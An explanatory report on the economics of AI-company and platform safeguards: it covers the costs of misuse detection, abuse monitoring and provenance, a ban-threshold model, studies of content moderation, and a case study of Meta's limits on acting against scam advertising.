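# Why AI companies do or do not pay for safeguards that reduce use of their products

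## What these safeguards are and how they cost a company use

Trust and safety is technology companies' name for the staff, rules and tools they use to find and stop abuse of their online services. Social networks and online marketplaces set up such teams first, and companies that sell access to AI models now have them too. In *What We Do*, the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the occupation's membership body, explains that someone has to determine which content and behaviour a service will accept. A safeguard is any measure a company adds to its product to prevent or detect harm done with it. Some safeguards pay for themselves, as a spam filter does for an email provider. Others lose the company users, revenue or goodwill, and companies pay for only some of these.

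### From a rule to an appeal

A large company splits the work among specialists. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* describes a dozen functions, several of which may fall to one person at a small firm. Policy staff write the rules, and engineers build models that apply them to more material than people could read. Operations staff manage the daily queue of flagged items and any vendor hired to review them. Investigators trace networks of abusers, and data scientists estimate how much abuse gets through. *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), in the technology newsletter Platformer, describes panels at TSPA's 2025 conference on apps that make fake nude pictures, checking users' ages to comply with new laws, and identifying AI-generated content. Charlotte Willner, who runs TSPA, told the newsletter that the entire point of the industry is for the people in it to go unseen.

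Suppose a company forbids the use of its chatbot for phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up their passwords. Policy staff first define what counts, which would include a fake bank notice but perhaps not a mock attack that a firm's security team runs on its own employees. Engineers then build a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, in this case allowed and disallowed. The classifier gives each request a score, and the company chooses the score above which it acts.

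Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company can respond to harmful use of its Claude models. The system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer away from harm or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely. When staff find a pattern of violations, they can warn the account holder or close the account. A company's ban threshold is how certain it must be that an account is abusive before it acts, and it can be calculated from how much harm each kind of mistake does. Users can appeal a decision they think is wrong, and a reviewer looks at it again. TSPA's *Trust & Safety Curriculum Overview* places appeals next to quality assurance and metrics, which makes sense because each overturned decision helps show where the classifier or the rule went wrong.

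### Misuse detection, abuse monitoring and provenance

Misuse detection means automatically checking individual requests or answers to flag or block harmful use of an AI model. For example, if someone asks a chatbot for an email that poses as his neighbour's bank, a classifier might block the reply before he sees it. The check doesn't require a record of earlier requests or answers, so the company can discard the text a moment later.

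Abuse monitoring is the analysis of activity across many sessions and accounts to find misuse that isn't apparent from any single request. For example, a romance scammer might ask for a warm greeting, then a translation and, a week later, a story about an unexpected hospital bill. A filter would allow each of these requests, but forty accounts asking for the same hospital story would look suspicious. One method Anthropic uses, hierarchical summarization, summarizes each interaction and then analyzes the summaries together, which can raise concerns about an account even when each interaction looks harmless.

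Abuse monitoring needs stored records to catch the most sophisticated misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that such misuse can involve tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, which a system cannot connect if it checks each interaction and immediately discards the data. Abuse monitoring therefore conflicts with zero data retention, a contract term under which an AI provider discards a customer's prompts and answers once it has processed them.

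Provenance is information showing where a piece of content came from, including whether an AI system made it. For example, if a picture of a flooded high street circulates in a town's group chat, a label on the file can show that an image generator produced it. Provenance information can be a visible label, data attached to the file, or a watermark, which is a hidden statistical or visual pattern placed in AI output so that a detector can recognise it later. A watermark doesn't block anything, but it can help people who later see the picture decide whether to believe it.

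### Five costs

**Running cost** is the easiest to see. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2019 that the company would spend 5% of its revenue, or $3.7 billion, on content moderation. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) notes that this was more than Twitter's annual revenue. At an AI company, much of the running cost is for computing. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and this uses chips that could otherwise be answering requests.

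**Delay or friction** affects people who were going to get their answer anyway. A check can make them wait or prove who they are, or it can send their question to a weaker model. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, sends some questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's own figure that this happens in under 5% of sessions. That figure counts both attackers and chemistry students, and the share can be much larger for the few professions that ask such questions all day.

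**False positives** are legitimate users, requests or advertisers that a company wrongly flags as abusive. Their number depends on the scale of enforcement as much as on its accuracy. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). If 1% of those bans were mistakes (the true rate could be higher or lower), Anthropic closed 14,500 legitimate accounts.

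**Lost violating revenue** is the money a company gives up when it stops activity that breaks its own rules. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, describe how platforms earn this money. Fraudulent advertisers and sellers of illegal goods pay the platform directly. Abusive users pay nothing, but they enlarge the audience that advertisers pay to reach, and provocative conspiracy theories keep other people scrolling. The link is simpler for an AI company, because a scammer's subscription fee brings in as much revenue as any other customer's.

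**Customers who dislike being monitored or having their output marked** may leave even if the safeguard never makes an error. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that the company would keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, starting on 9 June 2026. This changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept for safety purposes, but it did affect organisations with zero data retention. By Anthropic's account, many of them, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use on those terms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists the retention problem among the likely reasons why Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter of 2026. He also lists several unpopular models and a strong rival, so the effect of retention alone is unknown. Marking can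 put people off too. OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT's text and then held it back.

The three safeguards incur these costs very unevenly:

| | Misuse detection | Abuse monitoring | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | High: a classifier reads every request and answer | High: storage, analysis and investigators | Lower: adding the mark, and maintaining a detector |
| Delay or friction | The main cost: waits, refusals, weaker answers | Little during use, but legal and security reviews before a business signs | Almost none |
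| False positives | A blocked request, which the user can often rephrase | A closed account, with everything in it | Human work that a detector attributes to AI |
| Lost violating revenue | Some, as abusers give up | The most, since whole accounts and networks go | Some, from users who meant to deceive |
| Dislike of being watched or marked | Mild, if the company keeps nothing | Strong, above all among regulated businesses | Strong among people who would rather not show that they used AI |

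### Outside harm

Nearly all of these costs appear in the company's own figures, some within a day, but much of the benefit doesn't, because it comes from preventing outside harm. This is harm to people other than the company and its paying customers, so it is missing from the company's accounts unless something puts it there. Spier and Van Loo call the victims "involuntary bystanders". Their example is a celebrity whose face is put into a pornographic video. She suffers even if she has no account on the site that spreads it, so she can't protect herself by staying away. Economists have long described the same problem with a factory and the people downwind of it.

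Suppose a safeguard costs the company C, brings the company a benefit of B, and prevents harm to outsiders worth H. The company gains if B is greater than C, while society as a whole gains if B + H is greater than C. A safeguard whose cost lies between B and B + H therefore benefits society but loses the company money. For example, a filter might cost $5 million a year in computing and lost customers, save the company and its customers $2 million in fraud, and save outsiders $20 million. A company that counts only its own money will reject it.

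A company can neglect safeguards without anyone there wishing harm, because its staff see the lost use more readily than the harm. The product manager sees how many people abandoned a conversation after a refusal. The sales team hears from a bank that won't accept data retention, and the support desk hears from a nurse whose question about overdoses was blocked by a filter. But a pensioner who lost her savings to a phishing email doesn't know which chatbot wrote it, so she complains to her bank. The law could in principle deter scammers without involving the company by making them pay for the damage, but Spier and Van Loo argue that online abusers are often anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay.

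Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows how the accounts leave such people out. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to the rest of the public. A prospectus is meant to inform investors about their own money. The company's legal structure partly offsets this. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct materially affects. So its directors have to weigh H, though the duty doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

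### Safeguards that attract customers

Safety and use conflict only partly, because people also leave services that feel unsafe. In a well-known version of this argument, the legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell hold that firms have strong reasons to make products safer even without liability, since buyers will pay extra for safety. Spier and Van Loo accept that this can work when the potential victims are customers who understand the risk, but they think it fails for bystanders.

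Social media users seem to choose platforms partly by how strict the moderation is, with some moving toward looser rules and others toward stricter ones. ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022) describes a surge of new users at Gab, a network with a far-right following, when the larger platforms suspended Donald Trump. It also describes a later migration to Mastodon by people who feared that Elon Musk would relax moderation at Twitter.

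Liu and colleagues work out when moderation enlarges a platform's audience. Their users range from 0, the mildest, to 1, the most extreme. A user at point x gains αx from posting, so extreme users enjoy posting most. Everyone gains v from reading, minus a penalty for each post more extreme than their own views. The platform removes everything above a cutoff. If removal works perfectly, an advertising-funded platform gains from moderating whenever α² is smaller than 2v, which roughly means that people care more about reading than about posting. With α = 0.3 and v = 0.32, the mildest 37% of users stay away from an unmoderated platform, leaving it with 63%. Banning the most extreme fifth brings the mild users back and raises the audience to 80%. Stricter rules would shrink the audience again, so the platform stops there. Its choice does not account for the harm that the remaining posts do to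 people who never log in.

Anthropic responded to the retention dispute with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the system had reached public beta in November 2026. Anthropic's automated systems scan the records for serious misuse and send any flags to the customer's own staff. In a testimonial in Anthropic's own announcement, one partner said the arrangement allowed it to use AI in regulated parts of its business where it previously couldn't. The customers mostly praise their control over the data. They were also comparing the new system with 30-day retention by Anthropic, and might have been happier still with no monitoring. But the system looks for stolen passwords and keys as well as attacks on third parties. A bank has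 good reason to want that protection, and a safeguard is easier to sell when more of the harm it prevents would have fallen on the customer.

### Platforms and AI companies

Platforms host what others post and earn most of their money from advertising, while AI companies produce the output themselves and earn most of theirs from subscriptions and business contracts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $13.06 billion from usage charges and $3.22 billion from subscriptions, according to a reading of its prospectus in the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). These differences change several of the five costs. An AI company can check an answer before anyone sees it, whereas a platform often finds a harmful post only after the damage has begun. Closing an abusive free account shrinks the audience a platform sells to advertisers, but it may save an AI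 company money because the account mostly uses up computing power. But a few thousand large customers can push back against monitoring much harder than millions of people who pay nothing. Who pays also affects how strict a company wants to be. *Content Moderation and Advertising in Social Media Platforms* finds that an advertising-funded platform will probably moderate too little for society's good when its advertisers and users have matching tastes for unsafe content. In Liu and colleagues' model, a subscription-funded platform that chooses to moderate does so more strictly than an advertising-funded one. It also always gains from better moderation technology, while the advertising-funded platform may not. These results may not apply to AI companies, because the model's users pay to avoid each other's posts, and a chatbot's subscribers mostly never see how others use it.

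## How a company decides how much abuse to stop

A company that suspects an account of abuse can err by banning a legitimate customer or by leaving an abuser alone. The cost of each mistake determines how strong the company's suspicion must be before it bans an account.

### The ban threshold

Let p be the probability that an account is abusive, v the value of a legitimate customer to the company, and r the revenue from an abusive one. Let L be the company's own expected loss if it leaves the abuser alone. Closing an abusive account saves L but gives up r, so the company gains L − r. Closing a legitimate account loses v. Acting therefore pays when

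p(L − r) > (1 − p)v

which rearranges to

p > v / (v + L − r).

The right-hand side is the ban threshold. If v = $100, r = $60 and L = $90, the threshold is 100/130, or 77%. Suppose the company finds 1,000 accounts that each have a 70% chance of being abusive. Closing them all would gain it $30 on each of the 700 expected abusers, or $21,000, and lose it $100 on each of the 300 expected legitimate customers, or $30,000, so it leaves them open. If L rises to $200, the threshold falls to 42%. Closing the same accounts would then gain $98,000 and still lose $30,000, so the company closes them.

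If L is no larger than r, the company gains nothing by removing an abuser, even when it is certain of the abuse. An abuser who brings in $60 (r) and costs the company $50 (L) is a profitable customer. A threshold near 100% suggests that a company gains little by removing abusers. For example, Meta's 95% threshold for banning suspected scam advertisers would maximise profit if L − r were about 1/19 of v.

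The formula leaves out harm to outsiders. If the company also had to pay $500 for the harm each abuser does to them, the 77% threshold would fall to 16%. But v is only what a legitimate customer is worth to the company. Someone who loses years of saved work to a mistaken ban may suffer much more than that, and counting the customer's loss as well would raise the threshold again.

Reaching 77% certainty is hard because abusers are usually rare. Suppose 1,000 accounts in a million are abusive, and a classifier flags 90% of them and 1% of the legitimate ones. It will flag 900 abusers and 9,990 legitimate customers, so a flagged account has about an 8% chance of being abusive. Investigators can raise that figure by examining the flagged accounts, but they also cost money.

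A company can justify milder measures with less certainty that a customer is an abuser. Suppose an identity check drives away 80% of abusers and 10% of legitimate customers. With the original numbers, the company gains an average of $24 for each abuser it checks and loses an average of $10 for each legitimate customer. The check is worthwhile once the company is about 29% sure that a customer is an abuser, which is far below the threshold for a ban.

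### What the company stands to lose

The four main parts of L are fines, damages paid to victims, lost advertisers and lost users. Each part is the probability of that loss multiplied by its size. For example, if a company sees a one in ten chance of a $50 million fine for ignoring a million abusive accounts, the fine adds $5 to L for each account.

The economist Rafael Jiménez-Durán argued in ProMarket that the risk of losing users is the main reason social media platforms moderate content. Platforms began moderating well before governments threatened to regulate them, and by 2022 Facebook had paid only €2 million in fines under NetzDG, Germany's law against online hate speech. Platforms can also protect advertisers without removing posts, by adjusting how many ads each person sees. People who see more ads spend less time on the platform, so showing more ads to users who post hate reduces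 the amount of hate.

The small fines are weaker evidence than they look, because a company that obeys the law for fear of a fine doesn't pay one. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz) finds that NetzDG made posts less hateful. L should include the fine a company expects if it does nothing, which can be far larger than any it has paid.

### Models of a profit-seeking platform

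The threshold treats each account separately. On a social network, though, one person's posts affect whether other people stay, so economists have modelled how strict the whole platform should be.

In Liu and colleagues' model, an advertising-funded platform chooses the rules that give it the largest audience. A subscription platform also sets a fee, and stricter rules shrink its audience but make the mildest users willing to pay more. If v now stands for the enjoyment of reading, the advertising platform removes everyone more extreme than √(2v), and the subscription platform removes everyone more extreme than √(2v/3). When v is such that the advertising platform bans the most extreme 20% of users, the subscription platform bans the most extreme 54%. A planner who maximised users' total enjoyment would, if they moderated at all, be stricter than the advertising platform but less strict than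 the subscription platform. That total doesn't include harm to people who aren't on the platform.

However, a subscription platform is less likely to moderate at all. Without moderation, its fee already keeps the mildest users away, and those who remain mind extreme posts less. Liu and colleagues checked the written rules of 103 social media sites and found only two that did no moderation, both funded mainly by subscriptions. Among the rest, advertising-funded sites tended to have looser rules. This pattern fits the model, but Liu and colleagues don't consider it conclusive, and a site's written rules may differ from what it enforces.

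The model's oddest result is that a platform can earn more from advertising when its moderation software is slightly imperfect than when it is perfect. The software removes a post that breaks the rules with probability ½ + k, and wrongly removes an acceptable one with probability ½ − k, so it is no better than chance at k = 0 and perfect at k = ½. Perfect software keeps all the extreme users away, because they know that nobody will see their posts. Slightly worse software lets some of their posts through, so some of them join, and advertisers pay as much to reach them as anyone else. The mistakes also drive away some mild users, but if people don't mind much when their posts are deleted, the platform gains more extreme users than it loses mild ones.

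An advertising platform might turn down perfect moderation software even if it were free, but a subscription platform never would, because better software brings it more users and lets it charge each of them more. Liu and colleagues therefore doubt that platforms whose executives blame poor technology will always improve it. Once the software is accurate enough, further improvement leads both kinds of platform to relax their standards, because they no longer have to remove as much to keep mild users happy.

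Unlike the model above, *Content Moderation and Advertising in Social Media Platforms*, by Leonardo Madio and Martin Quinn, assumes that advertisers care what appears next to their ads. The platform is a monopoly that chooses the price of ads and what share of unsafe (but not clearly illegal) content to remove. Removing more protects advertisers' reputations and also changes the size of their audience, because some users dislike unsafe content and others come for it.

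Moderation is profitable for a platform only if the reputation an advertiser loses from each unit of unsafe content is worth more than what the advertiser earns from the extra users that unit attracts. If users dislike unsafe content, it drives them away, so some moderation is always profitable. If they like it enough, the platform removes nothing and accepts that some advertisers will stay away.

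A platform keeps moderating more as advertisers become more sensitive to unsafe content only if moderation is cheap. With the paper's illustrative values for expensive moderation and users who mildly enjoy unsafe content, the platform removes about 10% of that content when λ, the advertisers' sensitivity, is 0.3, 13% when it is 0.5, and 10% again when it is 0.7. At 0.7, the remaining unsafe content puts advertisers off so much that the platform has to charge them much less, and it earns too little from each extra advertiser to justify removing more.

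Madio and Quinn find that a platform can also moderate more than is best for society, typically when users hardly care about unsafe content but advertisers care a great deal. Taxing the platform's advertising revenue makes it moderate less, because it keeps less of what a safer platform would earn. A legal minimum level of moderation makes the platform safer, and advertisers gain even though the platform charges them more. Users may be worse off, because a safer platform attracts more ads.

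Many services now both sell subscriptions and show ads. In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026) study such a monopoly, which offers a menu of plans to people who value its content differently. Suppose a keen user values the full service at $20 and the free version with ads at $5. The platform can charge her only $15, since at any higher price she would choose the free version. If better content adds $3 to the value of both versions, the most the platform can charge her is still $15. Without a free version, it could have raised its price from $20 to $23.

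The authors conclude that more profitable advertising can weaken the platform's incentive to invest in quality, because the platform then gives more content to people who pay little or nothing and gains less from improving it. Moderation is arguably one kind of quality, but the model is about the quality of items such as articles or films. It has no abusive users, and nobody in it leaves because of what another user posts. As the authors acknowledge, Choi and Jeon had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about mixed business models, because their model treated all consumers as alike and left out the menu of plans.

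### Experiments on toxicity and engagement

*The Economics of Content Moderation* (Jiménez-Durán, 2021) models moderation as a choice about quality, and the time users spend watching ads as the price they pay. In this model, a platform moderates until a little more moderation would cost as much as it adds in advertising revenue. Since moderation costs money, it can be profitable only if at least some users respond by becoming more active, and theory can't establish whether they do.

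To find out, he collected about 6,000 tweets containing slurs in July and August 2020, one from each user, and reported a random half of them to Twitter. Reporting made removal 66% more likely, but removals were so rare that this was a rise of only 1.4 percentage points. The users whose tweets he reported didn't become measurably less active or less hateful. The people they had replied to became about 10% more active over the next three weeks, which he estimates at ten extra minutes a week. He later gave a figure of 13 minutes in ProMarket for hateful replies alone.

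This suggests that protecting the targets of abuse can pay for itself, but the evidence is narrow. One disability slur accounts for 98% of the sample, and the researcher estimated time spent on Twitter from the number of tweets and likes. The effect also looks large for so few removals. Twitter told him that another 6.6% of the reported accounts had violated its rules, but he could see no sanction on them. If his reports led Twitter to act against only about 8% of the reported accounts, the people those accounts had replied to would have had to more than double their activity to raise the average by 10%. Either Twitter acted much more often than he could see, or the estimate is too high.

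He also surveyed 3,000 Twitter users, telling some that Twitter acts on 3.6% of hateful tweets and others that it acts on 9.1%. Both groups wanted about $34 to give up social media for a week. He infers that Twitter's moderation was neither much too strict nor much too lax for its users. But the typical respondent had guessed 36% before hearing either figure, so both groups learned that moderation was far rarer than they had thought. Comparing responses to 3.6% and 9.1% may not reveal much about how people would value a platform that removed most hate.

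In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues found that hiding toxic text reduces social media use. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension whose exact purpose they kept vague. For two weeks it only recorded what people did. For the next six weeks it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of them, usually within half a second, and other posts moved up to fill the gaps. The extension hid anything its software estimated that more than three in ten people would call toxic. This was about 7% of what the platforms would otherwise have shown, and hiding it cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

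Participants spent 9% less time on Facebook, or 1.3 fewer minutes a day, and saw 27% fewer ads there. They spent 7% less time on YouTube. Their time on Twitter didn't change detectably, but they opened the site less often. They also saw about 6% fewer ads there, although this estimate is only marginally significant. At 2022 prices, the estimated loss in advertising revenue for Facebook and Twitter together was $440, which is about 60 cents per participant over six weeks, or roughly $5 per participant a year.

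Some of the lost use went to competitors. People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly social networks such as Reddit, so a platform that reduces toxic content alone probably loses more use than it would if its competitors did the same. The participants' own posts also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This benefits other users, including those on rival platforms, but the first platform earns nothing from that benefit.

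People don't necessarily enjoy what keeps them on a site. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Profanity alone had no such effect, and people found profane posts more entertaining than the clean versions.

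The browser experiment also has limits. Its extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants said they spent about 60% of their Twitter time and 56% of their Facebook time. Democrats were overrepresented among the participants. The revenue estimate assumes that advertisers wouldn't pay more to appear in a cleaner feed, and nobody has good causal evidence on that. Most importantly, the extension changed the feeds of only a few hundred people, so the experiment couldn't show whether people who had left because of harassment would return to a cleaner platform, or whether new users would join.

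The two Twitter findings are compatible because a hateful reply has one target and many spectators. Removing it may bring the target back while giving the spectators less to look at. Whether a platform gains overall depends on the size of each group and how strongly its members react, which neither experiment measures for a whole platform.

NetzDG comes closer, since it changed entire platforms at once. Jiménez Durán and colleagues find that use of the moderated platforms rose after the law came in, which is evidence against the idea that moderation always drives users away. They also find that hate crimes against refugees fell, a benefit that would not show up in any platform's revenue.

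Changing how a platform ranks posts also gives mixed results. Kalra (2025) replaced the ranking algorithm with random posts in an experiment on 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but use fell by 35%. Random posts are also less likely to match users' other interests, so much of the fall in use may have nothing to do with toxicity. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a less drastic change to ranking on the social network Bluesky, which showed people less contentious content and still gave them a positive experience. That is encouraging, but enjoyment isn't the same as time spent or ads seen, and the survey experiment with toxic posts suggests that enjoyment and engagement can move in opposite directions.

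### What the calculation leaves out

All these models assume that the company wants only money. Liu and colleagues show that a platform "does not need to care about any social cause" to moderate. But a manager who does care may choose the same rules, so we can't infer the motive from the rules alone. The two motives lead to different choices when conviction conflicts with profit. Elon Musk's plan to relax moderation at Twitter in 2022 alarmed advertisers, and some luxury brands left or paused their ads. An owner interested only in revenue might have dropped the plan. Conviction can also lead a manager to pay for a safeguard that loses money, as long as the owners allow it.

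Staff can also put pressure on a company. An engineer who resigns over a lax policy leaves the company with a vacancy and perhaps a delayed product. But she resigns over the policy as a whole, so the cost of her departure isn't part of L for any single account, and a company that sets its threshold account by account will miss it.

Very rare harms are hard to estimate, even for a company that wants to count everything. Suppose an abusive account might cause a disaster that would cost the company $5 billion. If the chance is one in ten million, this adds $500 to L, and the threshold in the original example falls from 77% to 16%. If the chance is one in a billion, it adds $5, and the threshold falls only to 74%. No company has enough experience of such disasters to tell these probabilities apart, so someone has to choose a threshold by judgement. The company also can't lose more than it is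 worth. If the disaster would do $500 billion of damage and the company is worth $5 billion, the other $495 billion is left out of L.

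## How Meta limited its own action against scam advertising

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns almost all of its money from advertising, and some of its advertisers run scams. Its internal documents are the most detailed public record of a company calculating what its own enforcement would cost. Staff in Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams, among others, wrote them over about four years. Reuters described the documents in prize-winning stories in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints those stories.

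Leaked documents are good evidence that a rule or an estimate existed, but weaker evidence of how consistently staff followed the rule. Whoever leaked them may also have left out documents more favorable to Meta. In a statement in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta complained of a "selective view" that covers its efforts to measure fraud but not everything it did in response. This is plausible, but Meta has declined to give Reuters its own corrected figure for the most disputed estimate.

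### The money at stake

In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. These included ads for illegal casinos, sexual services and dubious health products. Staff separately estimated that Meta showed people 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said that Meta had made it to validate its planned spending on fighting fraud and other abuse. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) reports that Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, later gave a lower figure at a London conference. She said that Meta had deliberately counted broadly, including ads that were merely suspicious and some from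 honest businesses that scammers seemed to be copying. "Real scams", she said, might have brought in 3–4% of revenue in 2024. On revenue of $164.5 billion, that is between $4.9 billion and $6.6 billion, which is close to the leaked $7 billion, so the dispute is mainly about the other $9 billion of the estimate.

Meta would lose less than these figures by removing the ads, because other advertisers would buy many of the empty slots. If a scammer pays $4 for a slot and the next advertiser would pay $3.50, banning the scammer costs Meta 50 cents.

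### From a fraud score to a ban

Advertisers bid for ad space in an automated auction. Before the bidding, Meta's systems estimate the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans advertisers only if that probability is at least 95%. If it is lower but they still seem likely to be scammers, Meta lets them bid but makes them pay more to win. Staff called this a "penalty bid", and in 2024 they described it as a centrepiece of Meta's work against scams.

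Meta's ad auction adds a "quality" value to each bid, according to the County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), from a lawsuit against Meta. An advertiser who bids $2 for an ad with a quality value of $2 beats one who bids $3 for an ad with a value of 50 cents. A penalty has the opposite effect to a high quality value, so a suspected scammer has to bid more to win the same place.

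By the ban threshold formula, 95% is the most profitable threshold if Meta's gain from removing a scammer is one nineteenth of v, the value of a legitimate advertiser. That gain is L − r, the loss the scammer causes Meta minus the revenue he brings in. At that ratio, if v is $1,900, removing a scammer gains Meta $100, so Meta has to remove 19 scammers to make up for one mistaken ban.

The 95% threshold could mean that scammers cost Meta little more than they pay it, or that Meta very highly values legitimate advertisers, who may take their business to Google after a mistaken ban. The county quotes a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Meta had emphasised avoiding mistaken takedowns over safety, which supports the second explanation. But we can't tell from the threshold alone which is right, and Meta may not have chosen 95% by any such calculation.

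The penalty raises what Meta earns from each suspicious ad, which can weaken the financial case for a ban. Take the earlier example with v = $100, r = $60, L = $90 and a threshold of 77%. Suppose the penalty raises the price of an ad by 40%, and the scammer buys 20% fewer ads. Then r rises to $67.20. If L depends on how many ads people see, it falls to $72. Banning the scammer now gains Meta only $4.80, and the threshold rises to 95%. If the scammer buys 40% fewer ads, r falls to $50.40 and L falls to $54. The threshold then rises to 97%, even though the penalty has reduced both scams and Meta's revenue.

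Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Santa Clara County objects that Meta could instead reject ads it believes are probably scams. The penalty helps with an advertiser that is 60% likely to be a scammer, which Meta wouldn't have banned in the example anyway. But it makes things worse if Meta would otherwise have banned an advertiser that is 85% likely to be a scammer, and now keeps it and charges it more.

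Meta also tolerated more repeated offences from large advertisers than from small ones. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. Some difference is defensible, because an advertiser that runs sixty times as many ads will attract about sixty times as many mistaken flags. But mistaken flags don't explain the treatment of Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules on deceptive practices, and responded by charging it more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company.

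Some scams also fell outside Meta's rules, so a lower ban threshold wouldn't catch them. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies and that the rest violated the spirit of the policies but "not the letter".

### The revenue limit and the targets

In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted questionable advertisers to take action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. The limit counted lost revenue from both scams and harmless ads that the team blocked by mistake.

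Unlike a ban threshold, such a limit can stop a team from acting even when it is certain an ad is a scam. Staff estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. The team could have given up only about 4% of that, even if it never blocked an honest advertiser. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager's warning to "be cautious" suggests staff treated it as a constraint, though perhaps one they could exceed with permission.

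Meta planned larger reductions across the company. In October 2024, executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, with what they called a moderate approach, focused on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. They then decided to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. According to a separate document, the riskiest scam ads earned more than any likely settlement with regulators would cost. Stone denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced.

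Santa Clara County points out that Meta could meet a target of this kind by increasing its other revenue, without removing any scams. Meta's revenue rose to about $201 billion in 2025. If violating revenue had stayed at its 2024 level of $16.6 billion, that growth alone would have lowered its share of the total to 8.3%, about two thirds of the way to the target. Meeting the 7.3% target for the whole year would have cut the share by 28% but violating revenue by only about 12%, to $14.7 billion.

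### The China team

China's government bars its citizens from using Facebook, but lets Chinese companies advertise there to people abroad. These companies brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024. Meta staff calculated that about 19% of that money, or more than $3 billion, came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Meta sold most of this advertising through 11 large Chinese agencies, which let smaller agencies use their accounts. These accounts had special protection. When Meta's systems flagged one of their ads, it kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days if staff were busy. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

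In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with fraud from China. In the second half of the year, the share of Meta's revenue from China that came from banned ads fell from 19% to 9%. According to a document from late 2024, Meta then asked the team to pause as a result of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025, the share had risen back to about 16%.

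Stone said that Meta had always intended the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg hadn't ordered its closure. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes a post in which Stone explained the pivot as an instruction to fight scams globally rather than only in specific markets. He added that the teams had doubled their target for reducing fraud. Reuters couldn't establish exactly what Zuckerberg had asked for. Both accounts could be true, since a company can announce a global effort and still do less in the country where it has the most to gain. In February 2025, managers decided not to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of other countries' ads, and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this was to concentrate on the most serious harms worldwide.

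The fall to 9% is strong evidence that Meta could reduce these ads quickly when it tried. The ten-point drop equals about $1.8 billion a year in Chinese revenue, or 1.1% of Meta's total revenue in 2024. That is about seven times the share that the vetting team was later allowed to give up, although other advertisers would have replaced some of the money.

The cause of the rebound is less certain. The newly admitted agencies brought in $240 million a year, about half of it from ads that broke the rules. That accounts for less than one of the seven percentage points, unless these agencies grew quickly in 2025. Meta also restored its freeze on new agencies in late 2024 after seeing the harm they did, so most of the rebound must have come from elsewhere. Losing the team is an obvious possible cause, but scammers may also have become more active or learned to avoid the new checks.

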